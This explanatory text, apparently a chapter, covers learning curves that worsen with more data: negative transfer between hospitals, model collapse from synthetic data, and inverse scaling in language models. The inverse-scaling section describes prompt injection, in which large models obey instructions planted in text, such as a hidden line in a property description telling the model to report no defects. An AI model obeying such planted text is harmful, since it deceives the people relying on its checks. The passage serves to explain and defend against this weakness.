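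$$R(A(S_N))\le\min_{h\in\mathcal H}R(h)+\epsilon\quad\text{with probability at least }1-\delta.$$

The required sample size may depend on $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ but not on the distribution.

This guarantee is an upper bound on the excess error, the gap between the learner's error and that of the best model in its class. With $N$ examples, the bound is typically proportional to $1/\sqrt N$. Suppose it is 10 percentage points at 100 examples and 5 points at 400. A learner whose excess error is 2 points at 100 examples and 4 points at 400 satisfies the guarantee at both sizes, even though its excess error has doubled.

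Loog and colleagues point out that monotonicity and PAC learnability do not imply each other. The memorising learner from the first section is monotone but is not a PAC learner, and error can rise with more data on PAC-learnable problems. A theorem that bounds a learner's error is therefore no evidence that the next batch of data will help.

### Learners that never get worse, and their price

A learner can be monotone without learning anything. For example, one that ignores its training set and values every flat at the same price has the same expected error however much data it gets. It is harder to design a learner that is monotone and also learns from its data.

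Some simple learners improve on average with every added example. Loog and colleagues proved this for fitting the mean of a normal distribution with a known spread, even if the data are not normal, as long as they are bounded. This learner takes the mean of the data, so its average excess loss is proportional to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of examples.

Turan (2026), in *Learning Curves with Little Data*, found a related result for linear regression. If the learner takes a single, sufficiently small step of gradient descent from a fixed starting point, its expected error falls with every added example. This may be because one step depends only on averages over the training examples and avoids the division by small singular values that causes the peak in full least squares. But one small step leaves the model close to where it started, so a good starting point matters a great deal. Turan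 proposes choosing both the starting point and the step size from data.

A more general approach does not change the learner but controls when a new model replaces an old one. Loog and Viering describe a wrapper by Viering and colleagues that does this for any classifier. Each time new data arrive, the wrapper trains a new model and compares it with the current one on validation data. It replaces the current model only if the new one is significantly better. With high probability, the error rate then never rises.

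Suppose the lender compares two models on 2,000 validation flats, again counting a valuation as wrong if it misses by more than 10 per cent. The current model is wrong on 20 per cent of the flats and the new one on 19 per cent. They mostly make the same mistakes, so the comparison depends only on the flats where exactly one model is right. Say there are 200 of these, and the new model is right on 110. If the models were equally good, it would be right on about 100, give or take about 7, and a lead this large would occur about 8 per cent of the time. That is above the usual 5 per cent threshold, so the wrapper keeps the old model.

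The improvement may well be real. With 8,000 validation flats and the same proportions, the new model would win 440 of 800, which is 2.8 standard deviations above an even split, and the wrapper would switch to it. With only 2,000, the lender may miss a gain of one percentage point. Loog and Viering report that learners in the wrapper may improve more slowly. The lender also cannot use the validation flats for training.

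The lender needs a stricter threshold if it retrains often. If it tests 20 updates at a 5 per cent threshold and none is an improvement, the chance of at least one unjustified switch is about 64 per cent, assuming the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction keeps that chance below 5 per cent, but a new model then has to outperform the current one by a larger margin to replace it.

The wrapper handles dipping well. In the missed-payments example, about two in three training sets of five borrowers give a perfect classifier. Once the lender had one, it would keep it, because the flatter lines trained on thousands of borrowers would fail every comparison. The lender would still do better to add a squared term or change the loss, because the wrapper can only choose among the models it is given.

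In principle, a learner can avoid setting aside validation data. Loog and Viering describe two algorithms by Mhammedi that use Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a class of models can fit random labels, to decide when to switch. If the complexity is low, a lower training error is strong evidence of a lower test error, so the algorithms can compare models without separate data. Mhammedi argues that the second algorithm learns no more slowly than an ordinary learner, because its error bound matches a known limit on how fast any learner can improve. The method would be of little use with the large networks in the previous section. They can fit random labels exactly, so their complexity is too high for a low training error to be evidence for a switch.

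The broadest result is by Bousquet and colleagues, who found a way to turn a base learner for classification into a monotone one, so every PAC-learnable class has a monotone learner. They built on work by Pestov. The textbook *A Probabilistic Theory of Pattern Recognition* had conjectured that no classifier whose error approaches the lowest possible on every distribution could also be monotone. Pestov disproved this by constructing a monotone classifier of this kind, which divides the inputs into cells and takes a majority vote in each.

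The theorem guarantees that a monotone learner exists for each such class, but it doesn't make least squares or any other standard learner monotone. It applies to the share of wrong answers, whereas the lender's price formula uses squared loss, which has no upper limit. In 2022, Loog and Viering listed as an open question whether regression has learners that are monotone and approach the best possible predictions.

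All of these guarantees concern averages or high probabilities. Turan's experiments suggest that the average can be a poor summary, because test errors across random training sets were often skewed, with a few very bad results. A lender that can train its model several times should look at the worst result as well as the mean.

### Maximum likelihood when the model is right

Maximum likelihood is the standard way to fit a probability model. It chooses the parameters under which the observed data are most probable. For a normal distribution with known mean zero and unknown variance $v$, the estimate is the average of the squared observations:

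$$\hat v_n=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n z_i^2.$$

Loog, Viering and Mey proved that this estimate can get worse with more data, at any sample size, if the data are not normal. They could not say what happens if the data are normal. In December 2025, Sellke and Yin showed that for normal data, every additional example lowers the expected loss.

The loss here is the log loss on a new observation, minus the log loss of the true distribution. For a given estimate it equals

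$$\tfrac12\Big(\ln\frac{\hat v_n}{v}+\frac{v}{\hat v_n}-1\Big).$$

Underestimating the variance is much more costly than overestimating it. An estimate at a tenth of the true variance has an excess loss of about 3.3, and one at ten times the true variance has an excess loss of about 0.7. Averaging over training sets gives

$$\mathcal E_n=\tfrac12\Big[\psi\big(\tfrac n2\big)-\ln\tfrac n2+\frac{2}{n-2}\Big],$$

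where $\psi$, the digamma function, is the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. With one or two examples the expected loss is infinite, because estimates very close to zero are too common. It is 0.816 with three examples, 0.365 with four, 0.073 with ten and about 0.005 with 100.

The formula doesn't make it obvious that the loss always falls. The difference $\psi(n/2)-\ln(n/2)$ is negative and rises towards zero as $n$ grows, which pushes the loss up, while the last term pushes it down. The last term wins because the derivative of $\psi$ satisfies

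$$\psi'(t)=\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\frac{1}{(t+k)^2}<\frac1{t^2}+\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{(t+k)(t+k-1)}=\frac1{t^2}+\frac1t.$$

Treat $n$ as continuous, differentiate the square bracket and put $t=n/2$ in this bound. The result is

$$\tfrac12\psi'\big(\tfrac n2\big)-\frac1n-\frac{2}{(n-2)^2}<\frac{2}{n^2}-\frac{2}{(n-2)^2}<0.$$

Sellke and Yin proved the same for normal distributions in any number of dimensions, whether or not the mean is known, and for Gamma distributions with a known shape and an unknown scale. The Gamma family describes positive quantities such as waiting times. They also showed that each example helps less than the one before, so these curves have neither peaks nor sudden drops.

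The result covers linear regression with normally distributed features and noise. It is consistent with the peak at $n=d$ because it concerns log loss, while the peak is in squared error. A formula that reproduces its training prices exactly leaves no residual error, so maximum likelihood estimates the noise as zero, and the log loss on new flats is infinite. With an unknown mean, the expected log loss is finite only when the number of examples exceeds the number of variables, counting the price, by more than two. The guarantee therefore starts at sample sizes above the peak, where the squared error is already falling.

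Sellke and Yin write that variants of GPT-5.2 Pro, an OpenAI language model, derived all the results. They gave the models no proof strategy or intermediate steps. An unreleased version with more reasoning time proved the original theorem, and the public version later proved it on its first attempt. Sellke and Yin asked for extensions, checked the arguments and edited the text. They found one mathematical mistake that needed fixing, a reversed inequality that did not affect the rest.

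According to OpenAI's *Advancing science and math with GPT‑5.2* (2025), outside experts also reviewed the proof. The article promotes OpenAI's own product, but readers can check the one-dimensional argument above themselves in a few lines.

Loog and Viering asked about maximum likelihood for correctly specified models in general, and most of that question is still open. The new theorems do not cover, for example, a Gamma distribution whose shape is also unknown. For some models, the expected log loss is not a useful measure. If a learner estimates a coin's probability of heads by the observed share of heads, a sample with only tails leads it to give heads a probability of zero. Such a sample is possible at every sample size, so the expected log loss is always infinite.

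Sellke and Yin prove a much more general theorem for a different measure, which averages over cases generated by the fitted model instead of real ones. The theorem covers coins, counts and most textbook distributions. The proof uses the fact that an average of $n+1$ observations is the mean of the $n+1$ averages obtained by leaving one observation out. Because the measure is convex, its value for the full average is no larger than the mean of its values for the leave-one-out averages. However, the measure is of little use for judging the lender's losses, which depend on the flats that people actually sell.

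## Adding data from another source

In the cases so far, the added data come from the population the model is meant for. A lender that has already used every local sale might buy records from another city. The formula then has to fit a different mixture of sales. Even a learner that never peaks or dips on local data can get worse this way, which engineers call negative transfer.

### What a mismatch costs

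Suppose the same flat is worth different amounts in the two cities, and let $c^2$ be the average squared difference in value. If a share $p$ of the training sales comes from the other city, least squares with unlimited data converges to a weighted average of the two cities' coefficients. Its valuations of local flats are off by $p$ times the difference between the cities, which adds $p^2c^2$ to the test error. Adding more sales in the same proportion does not reduce this error.

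Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, worked out the full excess error for limited data. With $n$ sales in total, $d$ coefficients, noise variance $\sigma^2$ in both cities, and independent normal features of equal variance,

$$\text{excess error}\approx\frac{d}{n-d}\Big(\sigma^2+p(1-p)c^2\Big)+p^2c^2.$$

The first term is the error from fitting noise, which is slightly larger here because prices from two cities vary more than prices from one. It shrinks as sales are added. The second term is the error caused by the mismatch, and it grows with the share of outside sales. The table gives the excess error for a formula with 100 coefficients and $\sigma^2=1$.

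| Local sales | Sales from the other city | Similar city ($c^2=0.1$) | Dissimilar city ($c^2=0.5$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.102 | 0.108 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.079 | 0.184 |
| 1,000 | 9,000 | 0.091 | 0.416 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.030 | 0.131 |

A lender with 1,000 local sales cuts its error by more than a quarter if it adds 1,000 sales from the similar city, but a lender with 10,000 local sales triples its error if it adds 10,000 from that city. So whether a source helps depends on the amount of local data as well as on the source.

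The lender knows which city each flat is in, so it can avoid much of the damage by giving each city its own price level or coefficients. With images, a network can often infer the source from the image itself, which causes a different problem.

### A second hospital's X-rays

Suppose hospital A has 1,000 chest scans, of which 10 per cent show a disease, and hospital B has 1,000, of which 60 per cent do. A model that recognises only which hospital a scan came from, and no signs of disease, can label every scan from A healthy and every scan from B diseased. It is right on 900 scans from A and 600 from B, or 75 per cent in total, whereas always answering "healthy" is right on 65 per cent. But it misses all 100 sick patients at A and wrongly diagnoses all 400 healthy patients at B.

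A real network would combine this shortcut with evidence about the patient from the scan. Suppose a certain shadow appears on the scans of 80 per cent of sick patients and 20 per cent of healthy ones. The best rule for a model trained on B alone is to diagnose the disease whenever the shadow appears. This rule is right for 80 per cent of both sick and healthy patients at each hospital.

Healthy patients are so common at A that only 80 of the 260 people there with the shadow have the disease. Once A's scans are added, a model that can recognise the hospital therefore makes the fewest mistakes by calling everyone at A healthy. This raises its overall accuracy from 80 to 85 per cent but lowers its accuracy on A's sick patients from 80 per cent to zero.

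In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) looked for this effect in four public collections of chest X-rays, each with at least 100,000 images from a different hospital system. They trained a standard image network to detect one condition at a time, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart, first on one hospital's images and then on two hospitals' images together. They tested each version on new images from both hospitals. Twelve ordered pairs of hospitals and nine labels gave 108 comparisons.

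Compton and colleagues divided the test images into four groups, the sick and the healthy at each of two hospitals, and measured worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest of the four groups' accuracies. Adding the second hospital's images to the training data lowered it in 47 of the 108 comparisons, or 43 per cent. This share is surprisingly high, because the second hospital was also in the test, so adding its images made the training data more like the test data. When they kept the training set at its original size by replacing some of the first hospital's images with the second's, the share rose to 51 per cent, which shows that the extra volume had offset part of the harm.

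There is fairly strong evidence that the networks used the hospital as a shortcut. A model that does so should improve on patients whose hospital alone suggests the right answer and get worse on the others. This happened in 37 of the 47 harmful cases. The hospital was also easy to recognise. A simple classifier could identify it almost perfectly from the disease networks' internal activity, even for hospitals they had never trained on. Another network, trained to identify which of the four hospitals an image came from, was right 73 per cent of the time using only a central patch of 8 by 8 pixels.

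As in the example with A and B, adding a hospital with a lower disease rate generally did the most harm. The collection from the US National Institutes of Health, where only 1.3 per cent of images are labelled with pneumonia, lowered worst-group accuracy in 59 per cent of the tasks to which it was added. The MIMIC collection, where 6.8 per cent of images have that label, lowered it in 33 per cent. Extra data almost always helped the networks detect an enlarged heart but often made them worse at detecting pneumonia. Compton and colleagues suggest that pneumonia is harder to see, so a network gains more from using the hospital signal, but they did not test this.

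These results do not show that the average error rose. Compton and colleagues cite an earlier study in which training on two hospitals improved average accuracy, and in the example above the average improves while one group's accuracy falls to zero. Worst-group accuracy was also poor to begin with. Its median was 0.36 for an enlarged heart and 0.16 for pneumonia, so most of these networks were already failing one group of patients. Accuracy depends on the cut-off above which a model reports disease, and a better cut-off might have changed many of the comparisons.

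### When balancing the hospitals helps

If both hospitals have the same disease rate in the training data, knowing the hospital no longer helps a model guess the disease. In the example, keeping A's 100 sick patients and only 67 of its healthy ones would give A a disease rate of 60 per cent too, but would discard 833 of A's 1,000 scans.

Compton and colleagues balanced their hospital data in the same way. In the 47 cases where adding the second hospital's data had made the model worse, balancing improved on the unbalanced mixture 45 times. But only 33 of those 45 balanced mixtures also beat the single hospital, so in the other 12 it was still better to leave the second hospital out. In the 61 cases where adding the second hospital's data had not made the model worse, balancing did so 26 times, probably because it discarded images.

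Across all the comparisons, models trained on balanced data from two hospitals did worse than models trained on data from one in about 19 per cent of cases, compared with 43 per cent without balancing. Balanced mixtures did worse than unbalanced ones in about a quarter of all cases, but in only 16 per cent when Compton and colleagues kept the training set the same size. Balancing helped most when the two disease rates were far apart, because the shortcut is then most useful to the model and there is more to remove.

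Balancing can fail even when there are plenty of images. It breaks the link between hospital and disease in the dataset as a whole, but a link can remain among scans that look alike. Compton and colleagues cite a theoretical result that this can happen when the hospital cannot be identified with certainty from the image. Balancing failed most often for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and the hospital was indeed a little harder to identify in those scans, with 93 per cent accuracy against 99, but one condition is weak evidence for the explanation. The researchers did not test reweighting, which gives some images more influence in training instead of discarding any.

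### Choosing among several sources

A hospital with too few patients may have a dozen possible partners that could supply more data. In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) looked for a way to choose among them before training a full model on each. They used intensive-care records from 12 American hospitals to predict which patients would die, with 1,500 training patients and 400 test patients per hospital. They measured the AUC, which is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so guessing scores 0.5.

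Adding data from one hospital could improve predictions at a second hospital and worsen them at a third. Adding the patients of hospital 443 raised the AUC by 0.08 at hospital 243 and lowered it by 0.01 at hospital 420.

Shen and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between the benefit of more data and the harm from a shift in the data's distribution. They prove that adding a source moves the training mixture further from the target population if the source is sufficiently further from that population than the mixture is. This raises a known upper bound on the error, although the error itself can still fall. The proof therefore explains how added data can do harm, but a hospital cannot use it to predict whether a particular partner's data will.

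One proposed way for a hospital to choose which partners' data to add is to score how much each partner's patients differ from its own. The hospital trains a simple classifier to distinguish the two groups, then averages the probability it gives to "partner" over the partner's patients. This score is about 0.5 if the groups are alike, because the classifier can do no better than chance, and close to 1 if they are very different. The hospital then adds data from the partners with the lowest scores.

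| Training data for hospital 199 | AUC |
|---|---|
| Its own patients | 0.842 |
| Plus the three closest hospitals | 0.855 |
| Plus the three furthest hospitals | 0.826 |
| Plus a mixture from all the others | 0.842 |

The rule worked here, but the score is a weak predictor. Its correlation with the change in AUC from training at another hospital was −0.30, which accounts for only about 9 per cent of the variation. Differences in the hospitals' age, sex and race distributions or death rates had no significant correlation with that change. Another check, which needs the partner's outcomes, is to train a model on the partner's patients alone and test it on the hospital's own. The test result had a correlation of 0.47 with the effect of adding the partner's data.

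The effect of adding data also depended on the model. An LSTM, a type of neural network, improved slightly at hospital 443 even with data from the three furthest hospitals added. The score would probably be useless for the chest X-rays, because a classifier can identify every hospital from them almost perfectly, so all the scores would be close to 1.

### Correctly labelled cases that are not typical

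Hospitals may disagree about what counts as pneumonia, so inconsistent labels could cause some of the harm in such studies. Larsen and colleagues removed that possibility. In their setup, a learner receives $n$ random cases from the target population, plus extra cases chosen freely by someone who has seen the first $n$. Every label is correct, and at least one model in the learner's class labels every case correctly. The learner is tested only on the target population.

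The best learners for this kind of problem normally have an expected error proportional to $d/n$. Here $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of capacity equal to the largest number of cases that the class can label in every possible way. One of those learners, the one-inclusion graph algorithm, can be stuck at an error of 25 per cent when half the data are such additions. Others train several models on parts of the data and take a majority vote. For the best known of these, a fixed number of additions is enough to slow the error to

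$$\frac{d\ln(n/d)}{n},$$

apart from constant factors. With $d=10$ and $n=10{,}000$, the logarithm is about 7.

A simpler learner, which returns any model with no training errors, keeps this slower guarantee however many cases someone adds, because correct labels never rule out the model that is always right. Even the one-inclusion graph algorithm keeps its faster rate if whoever picks the extra cases hasn't seen the random ones. The damage therefore comes from choosing extra cases in response to the random ones, as a lender does when it studies its file and then buys sales records to fill the gaps.

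These worst cases are unlikely in practice, because a lender wouldn't deliberately choose flats that make its own formula worse. But the reassuring part of the result is also limited, because it holds only when the class of models contains a perfect one. If price rises along a curve and the formula is a straight line, adding many accurately recorded mansions tilts the line and misprices ordinary flats.

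### Data generated by other models

AI-generated text and images are another source whose distribution differs from the target, because the model that produced them learned from an earlier sample and can pass on its errors.

Suppose one sale in 1,000 is a houseboat. A generator learns the proportions of each kind of home from 1,000 real sales and produces 1,000 artificial ones, which become the training set for the next generator. Even if the first generator has the proportions exactly right, there is a 37 per cent chance that its output contains no houseboat. The next generator then gives houseboats a probability of zero, and no later generator can produce one. The shares of common types also fluctuate, and any share that reaches zero stays there, so after enough generations only one type of home is left.

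In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call this process model collapse. Early on, a model loses the rare cases, and later its output has little variety and little resemblance to the original data. Sampling error alone is enough to cause collapse, but it can be worse if the model cannot represent the true distribution or if training fails to find the best fit.

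"AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" reports an experiment with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. The model was trained further on Wikipedia articles, then wrote continuations of the passages, which became the training text for the next generation. Each generation was scored by its perplexity on real articles, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The extra training lowered the first model's perplexity from 115 to 34. When none of the original text was kept, later generations scored 20 to 28 points worse, and the ninth responded to a prompt about church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When a random 10 per cent of the original text was kept, and the models were trained for twice as many passes over the data, the loss was minor.

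Shumailov and colleagues generated text with beam search, which probably made this worse because it looks for the most probable continuation and so passes over rarer ones. In other experiments, error rose faster when the generation method favored probable words more strongly.

### Whether keeping the real data prevents collapse

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) object that nobody has to throw the old data away. They compared two methods, replacing the data in each generation and adding the new data to everything collected so far.

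The lender's formula shows the difference. Suppose it fits 100 coefficients to 1,000 real sales with noise variance 1, then produces 1,000 artificial prices from the formula plus fresh noise, fits again, and so on. If it trains each generation only on the latest artificial prices, each round adds a new error of the same size to the old ones. If it keeps everything, generation $i$ supplies only a fraction $1/i$ of the training data. The noise in that generation therefore moves the coefficients by $1/i$ as much and adds only $1/i^2$ as much squared error. With $T$ sales per generation, the excess errors after $g$ generations are

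$$\text{replace: }\ \frac{\sigma^2d}{T-d-1}\,g,\qquad \text{accumulate: }\ \frac{\sigma^2d}{T-d-1}\sum_{i=1}^{g}\frac1{i^2}.$$

The sum never exceeds $\pi^2/6\approx1.64$. The last column of the table shows the error if every generation had brought 1,000 new real sales instead.

| Generations | Replace with artificial prices | Keep all and add artificial prices | Keep all and add real sales |
|---|---|---|---|
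| 1 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| 2 | 0.222 | 0.139 | 0.053 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 0.172 | 0.010 |
| No limit | No finite value | 0.183 | 0 |

Accumulation keeps the error from growing without limit, but the formula is still worse than it was before the first artificial price was added. The artificial prices add no information about the market to the original 1,000 sales. If the lender adds its formula's valuations without noise, least squares returns the same formula. The training error falls because the formula fits its own valuations perfectly, and a careless team could mistake the drop for progress.

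Experiments with larger models gave similar results. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on short children's stories. Test error rose each time artificial stories replaced the training data, but it stayed level or fell when they were added to the existing data. Using ever larger artificial sets as replacements slowed the rise in error but did not stop it, so the benefit came from keeping the original stories and not just from having more text. The performance of a model that generates molecular shapes also held steady when data accumulated.

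A face generator was the exception. Its error still rose, though slowly, and it stopped producing details such as glasses. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also could not explain why another group's image generator got worse quickly even with accumulated data.

### Whether a small synthetic share matters

Dohmatob and colleagues reached an apparently opposite conclusion, that even 1 per cent of synthetic data can cause collapse. Their argument is based on the $p^2c^2$ term at the start of this section. If the synthetic share stays fixed as the dataset grows, the error stops falling at the value of that term, and only a share that shrinks to zero avoids this limit. Giving the synthetic data less weight doesn't solve the problem, because with enough real data the best weight tends to zero.

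For a share of 1 per cent, however, $p^2$ is 0.0001, so the dissimilar city's mismatch of $c^2=0.5$ gives a floor of 0.00005. A formula with 100 coefficients would need about two million sales before the ordinary error from noise fell that low. The floor is therefore negligible for a lender with 10,000 sales, but it could matter to a developer whose dataset is so large that little other error remains.

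Experiments by Dohmatob and colleagues support part of this theory. In networks that classified handwritten digits, the error levelled off as predicted. In a small language model trained on children's stories, moderate amounts of synthetic text slowed the improvement. They expect that it would eventually have stopped, but they did not observe this.

Much of the dispute comes from the word "collapse". Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of it in 28 papers. Some researchers call any rise in error collapse, while others require the error to grow without limit. *Position* describes an image generator whose error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The team that trained it called this collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the team's graph of the error as evidence that collapse had not happened.

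The two theories also make different assumptions about the mismatch. Dohmatob and colleagues fix $c^2$, so synthetic data stay equally wrong however much real data there is. In the accumulation model, the mismatch comes from the previous formula's error and would be smaller if that formula had trained on more real sales. The fixed mismatch is more realistic for text from a model with lasting faults, such as one that invents facts.

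By 2026, researchers broadly agree that the remedy is to include real data in training. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) says collapse is inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, and cites a proof that a high enough share of real data keeps training stable. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls a continuing supply of human data the standard mitigation. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that even 1 per cent of real data changes the outcome qualitatively. This is compatible with the claim about 1 per cent of synthetic data, because a little real data can stop the error from growing indefinitely even if a little synthetic data stops it from reaching zero.

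The right proportion of synthetic data is still unsettled. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) concludes only that developers must choose the amount carefully, and *Context Collapse* (2026) still lists several competing definitions of the harm they should avoid. Developers of language models can hardly leave synthetic data out, since *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) reports that it has become increasingly important in the later stages of training.

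Schaeffer and colleagues consider the most dramatic predictions unrealistic because they assume that developers delete all their real data. But they accept that the loss of rare cases is a real threat. Average error can hide this loss, so a team that uses synthetic data should test rare cases separately.

### A procedure for choosing sources

The lender can treat other cities, other companies' records and model-generated prices in the same way.

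1. **Set aside test cases from the target population before looking at any new source.** A lender that lends only in its own city should test only on local sales. A hospital group that will use one model at two sites needs test patients from both. Model-generated cases never belong in the test set.

2. **Record the source of every training case.** Without this the lender cannot balance the sources, give each its own coefficients or remove one later.

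3. **Rank the candidates using a sample of each.** A few hundred records are enough to compare how often the outcome occurs, check that the labels mean the same thing and compute a rough version of Shen and colleagues' score. The lender should leave postcodes out of the score, because they would identify the city at once and make every source look equally distant.

4. **Add one source at a time.** Train the model with and without it on the same repeated random splits, and compare the two on the target test cases. A further run at the original size, in which the new records replace some of the old, separates the effect of the mixture from the effect of volume. With 11 candidates there are 2,048 possible combinations, but adding the best remaining source at each step takes at most 66 comparisons. This can miss sources that help only in combination. It also gives luck many chances to pick a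 winner, so the final choice needs a check on fresh test data.

5. **Report the worst-served group as well as the average, with the number of cases in it.** At hospital 199, the three closest partners raised the AUC but cut the worst group's accuracy from 0.750 to 0.500. At hospital 443, the three closest raised the worst group's accuracy from 0.583 to 0.833. Shen and colleagues think the fall at hospital 199 probably reflects small samples. In a group of 12, three patients would account for either change. A result like this is a reason to collect more test cases from that group before deciding.

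6. **Keep the right to leave data out.** The lender should decide in advance how large a loss, on average or in any group, would rule a source out. If a source fails, the lender can try balancing it or fitting separate coefficients, and drop it if neither works. This is easier if the lender has paid only for a sample so far. It should repeat the comparison as its own file grows, because a city that helps a lender with 1,000 local sales can harm the same lender once it has 10,000.

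## Larger language models, longer pretraining and longer reasoning

A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large collection of text. Its average loss on new text falls predictably as developers enlarge it and train it on more text. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) still treat this as the general rule in *The Hot Mess of AI*. Broad measures of ability have also kept rising through 2026, due partly to larger models and partly to better training methods. The declines below are exceptions that affect particular tasks, or properties such as how well a model takes further training, and they can happen while average performance improves.

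### How a better predictor can do worse on a task

In one task, a language model has to end the quotation "Absence makes the heart grow" with the word "heavy", and its options are "heavy" and "fonder". People find this easy, but larger models tended to choose "fonder" more often.

The training objective helps to explain why. Suppose the proverb appears 1,000 times in the training text, 999 times with its usual ending and once with "heavy". A small model gives "fonder" a probability of 0.5 and "heavy" 0.01, so its average log loss on the last word is 0.70. A larger model has memorised the proverb and gives them 0.99 and 0.001. Its average loss is 0.017, but its loss on "heavy" is 6.9, compared with 4.6 for the small model. An instruction in the prompt should override the memorised ending, but few training texts contain an instruction like this one, so learning to obey it barely lowers the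 average loss. Next-token prediction is a surrogate loss, and here it favours the memorised ending over the one the prompt asks for.

The task, called Memo Trap, was one of 11 winners of the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues organised the contest and describe it in *Inverse Scaling* (2023). Entrants submitted 99 datasets, each with at least 300 questions, and showed how GPT-3 models of different sizes performed on them. The organisers then tested private models from Anthropic and DeepMind on the questions, to exclude tasks that only exploited a quirk of GPT-3. They also paid people to answer a sample of questions from each winning task, and these answers matched the official ones at least 98 per cent of the time.

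McKenzie and colleagues propose four causes for the declines.

| Proposed cause | Example of a winning task | Typical mistake of larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised text outweighs the prompt | Complete a proverb with a different ending | Give the familiar ending |
| The training text contains human errors | Judge this argument: if John has a pet, he has a dog; he has no dog; so he has no pet | Reject the valid conclusion |
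| An easier task resembles the real one | Round 93,786.33378597 to two significant digits | Round to two decimal places |
| Correct examples suggest a false rule | Judge whether a bet was wise, after examples in which only the wise bets won | Judge the bet by its outcome |

In the last task, one bet had a 94 per cent chance of losing $50 and a 6 per cent chance of winning $5. It loses $46.70 on average, so taking it was unwise even though the player happened to win.

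The causes are plausible, but McKenzie and colleagues inferred them from the results and did not test them by changing the training data. The evidence for imitated human errors is the weakest because it rests on one winning task. The right answer in that task is always "yes", so a model that only became more inclined to answer "no" would seem to have lost the ability to reason. The 11 winning tasks also do not show how common inverse scaling is, since the entrants were looking for it. The organisers awarded only third prizes because no entry showed convincingly enough that there would be serious consequences in real use.

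Training a model to follow instructions did not always help. On a task that asked models to repeat sentences exactly, including their spelling mistakes, the decline was steeper in two series of models trained this way. Adding solved examples to the prompt improved the trend on most tasks, but it made every model tested worse at rounding to significant digits.

A larger model can become more sensitive to bad input even as it improves overall. McKenzie and colleagues cite an experiment in which larger code-writing models wrote correct programs more often, but the performance gap between prompts with and without subtle bugs widened. A lender that uses a language model to summarise surveyors' reports, some of which contain mistakes, could see the same pattern. The average score would rise, and only a separate score for the faulty reports would show the growing gap.

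### When the decline reverses

On some of the winning tasks, accuracy rose again at larger model sizes. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested PaLM, a series of Google models, on all 11. The largest had 540 billion parameters and used about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. Accuracy fell and then rose on six tasks, kept falling on four and rose steadily on one.

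Their suggested explanation is that a medium-sized model has learned an easier "distractor" task but not yet the real one. Consider questions with two options, where the distractor task always leads to the wrong one. Suppose a model does the real task on a share $t$ of the questions, does the distractor task on a share $d$, and guesses on the rest. Then

$$\text{accuracy}=t+\tfrac12(1-t-d)=\tfrac12(1+t-d).$$

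A small model that can do neither task scores 50 per cent. A medium-sized one with $t=0.1$ and $d=0.7$ scores 20 per cent, and a large one with $t=0.9$ and $d=0.05$ scores about 93 per cent. Lack of ability alone doesn't explain the medium-sized model's score, because a model that merely lacked the ability would guess and get half the questions right.

A task with a U-shaped curve may still be unsolved. On four of the six such tasks, including Memo Trap, PaLM's largest model did worse than its smallest. Wei and colleagues found that putting one solved example in the prompt made performance U-shaped or flat on the four tasks with declining curves. When the example also spelled out the reasoning, models of every size judged arguments like the one about John's dog almost perfectly. But someone had to write a suitable example for each task, which few ordinary users would do.

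GPT-4's results in 2023 were also mixed. It was nearly perfect on the same argument task and did well on the betting task, but on Memo Trap it scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model.

One task showed the opposite reversal, with performance improving until training compute reached about $10^{21}$ operations and then getting worse. Models had to repeat or capitalise sentences and ignore any instructions inside them. Small models could not do the task at all, and large ones had become so good at following instructions that they followed the planted ones too. A lender that uses a model to check property descriptions faces the same problem if a seller hides a line telling the model to report no defects. McKenzie and colleagues expected this weakness to continue with scale unless training taught models to distinguish instructions from other text.

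All these results describe older models, from 2023 or earlier. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) returned to the contest's tasks with newer models that reason at length before answering. Performance declined little as the reasoning got longer. That is encouraging, but they varied the length of reasoning and not the size of the model, so their result cannot show whether a large current model still does worse on these tasks than a small one.

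Jeffares and van der Schaar use the term "edge cases" for surprising results that rarely matter in practice. Much of what the contest found probably fits that description. The planted instructions are the clearest exception, because an attacker can deliberately create the conditions that make the model fail.

### Fewer refusals and more wrong answers

A larger model can also become less reliable by attempting questions that a smaller one would have left unanswered. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou et al., *Nature*, 2024) compared successive models in the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on tasks such as addition, anagrams and science questions. The later models gave more correct answers, but they also avoided fewer questions, and a larger share of their failures were plausible wrong answers. They still made mistakes on some easy questions, and people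 who checked the answers often accepted wrong ones.

Whether this makes a model worse depends on the cost of a wrong answer. Take 100 questions and two invented models.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Score if a wrong answer costs 1 point | Score if it costs 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 40 | 20 | 40 | 20 | −20 |
| Newer | 60 | 30 | 10 | 30 | −30 |

Each right answer earns one point. Both models are right on two-thirds of the questions they attempt, but the newer one gives 20 more right answers and 10 more wrong ones. It is therefore the better choice only if a wrong answer loses less than two points. For a lender, a missed report of subsidence could easily cost much more than sending the report to a person.

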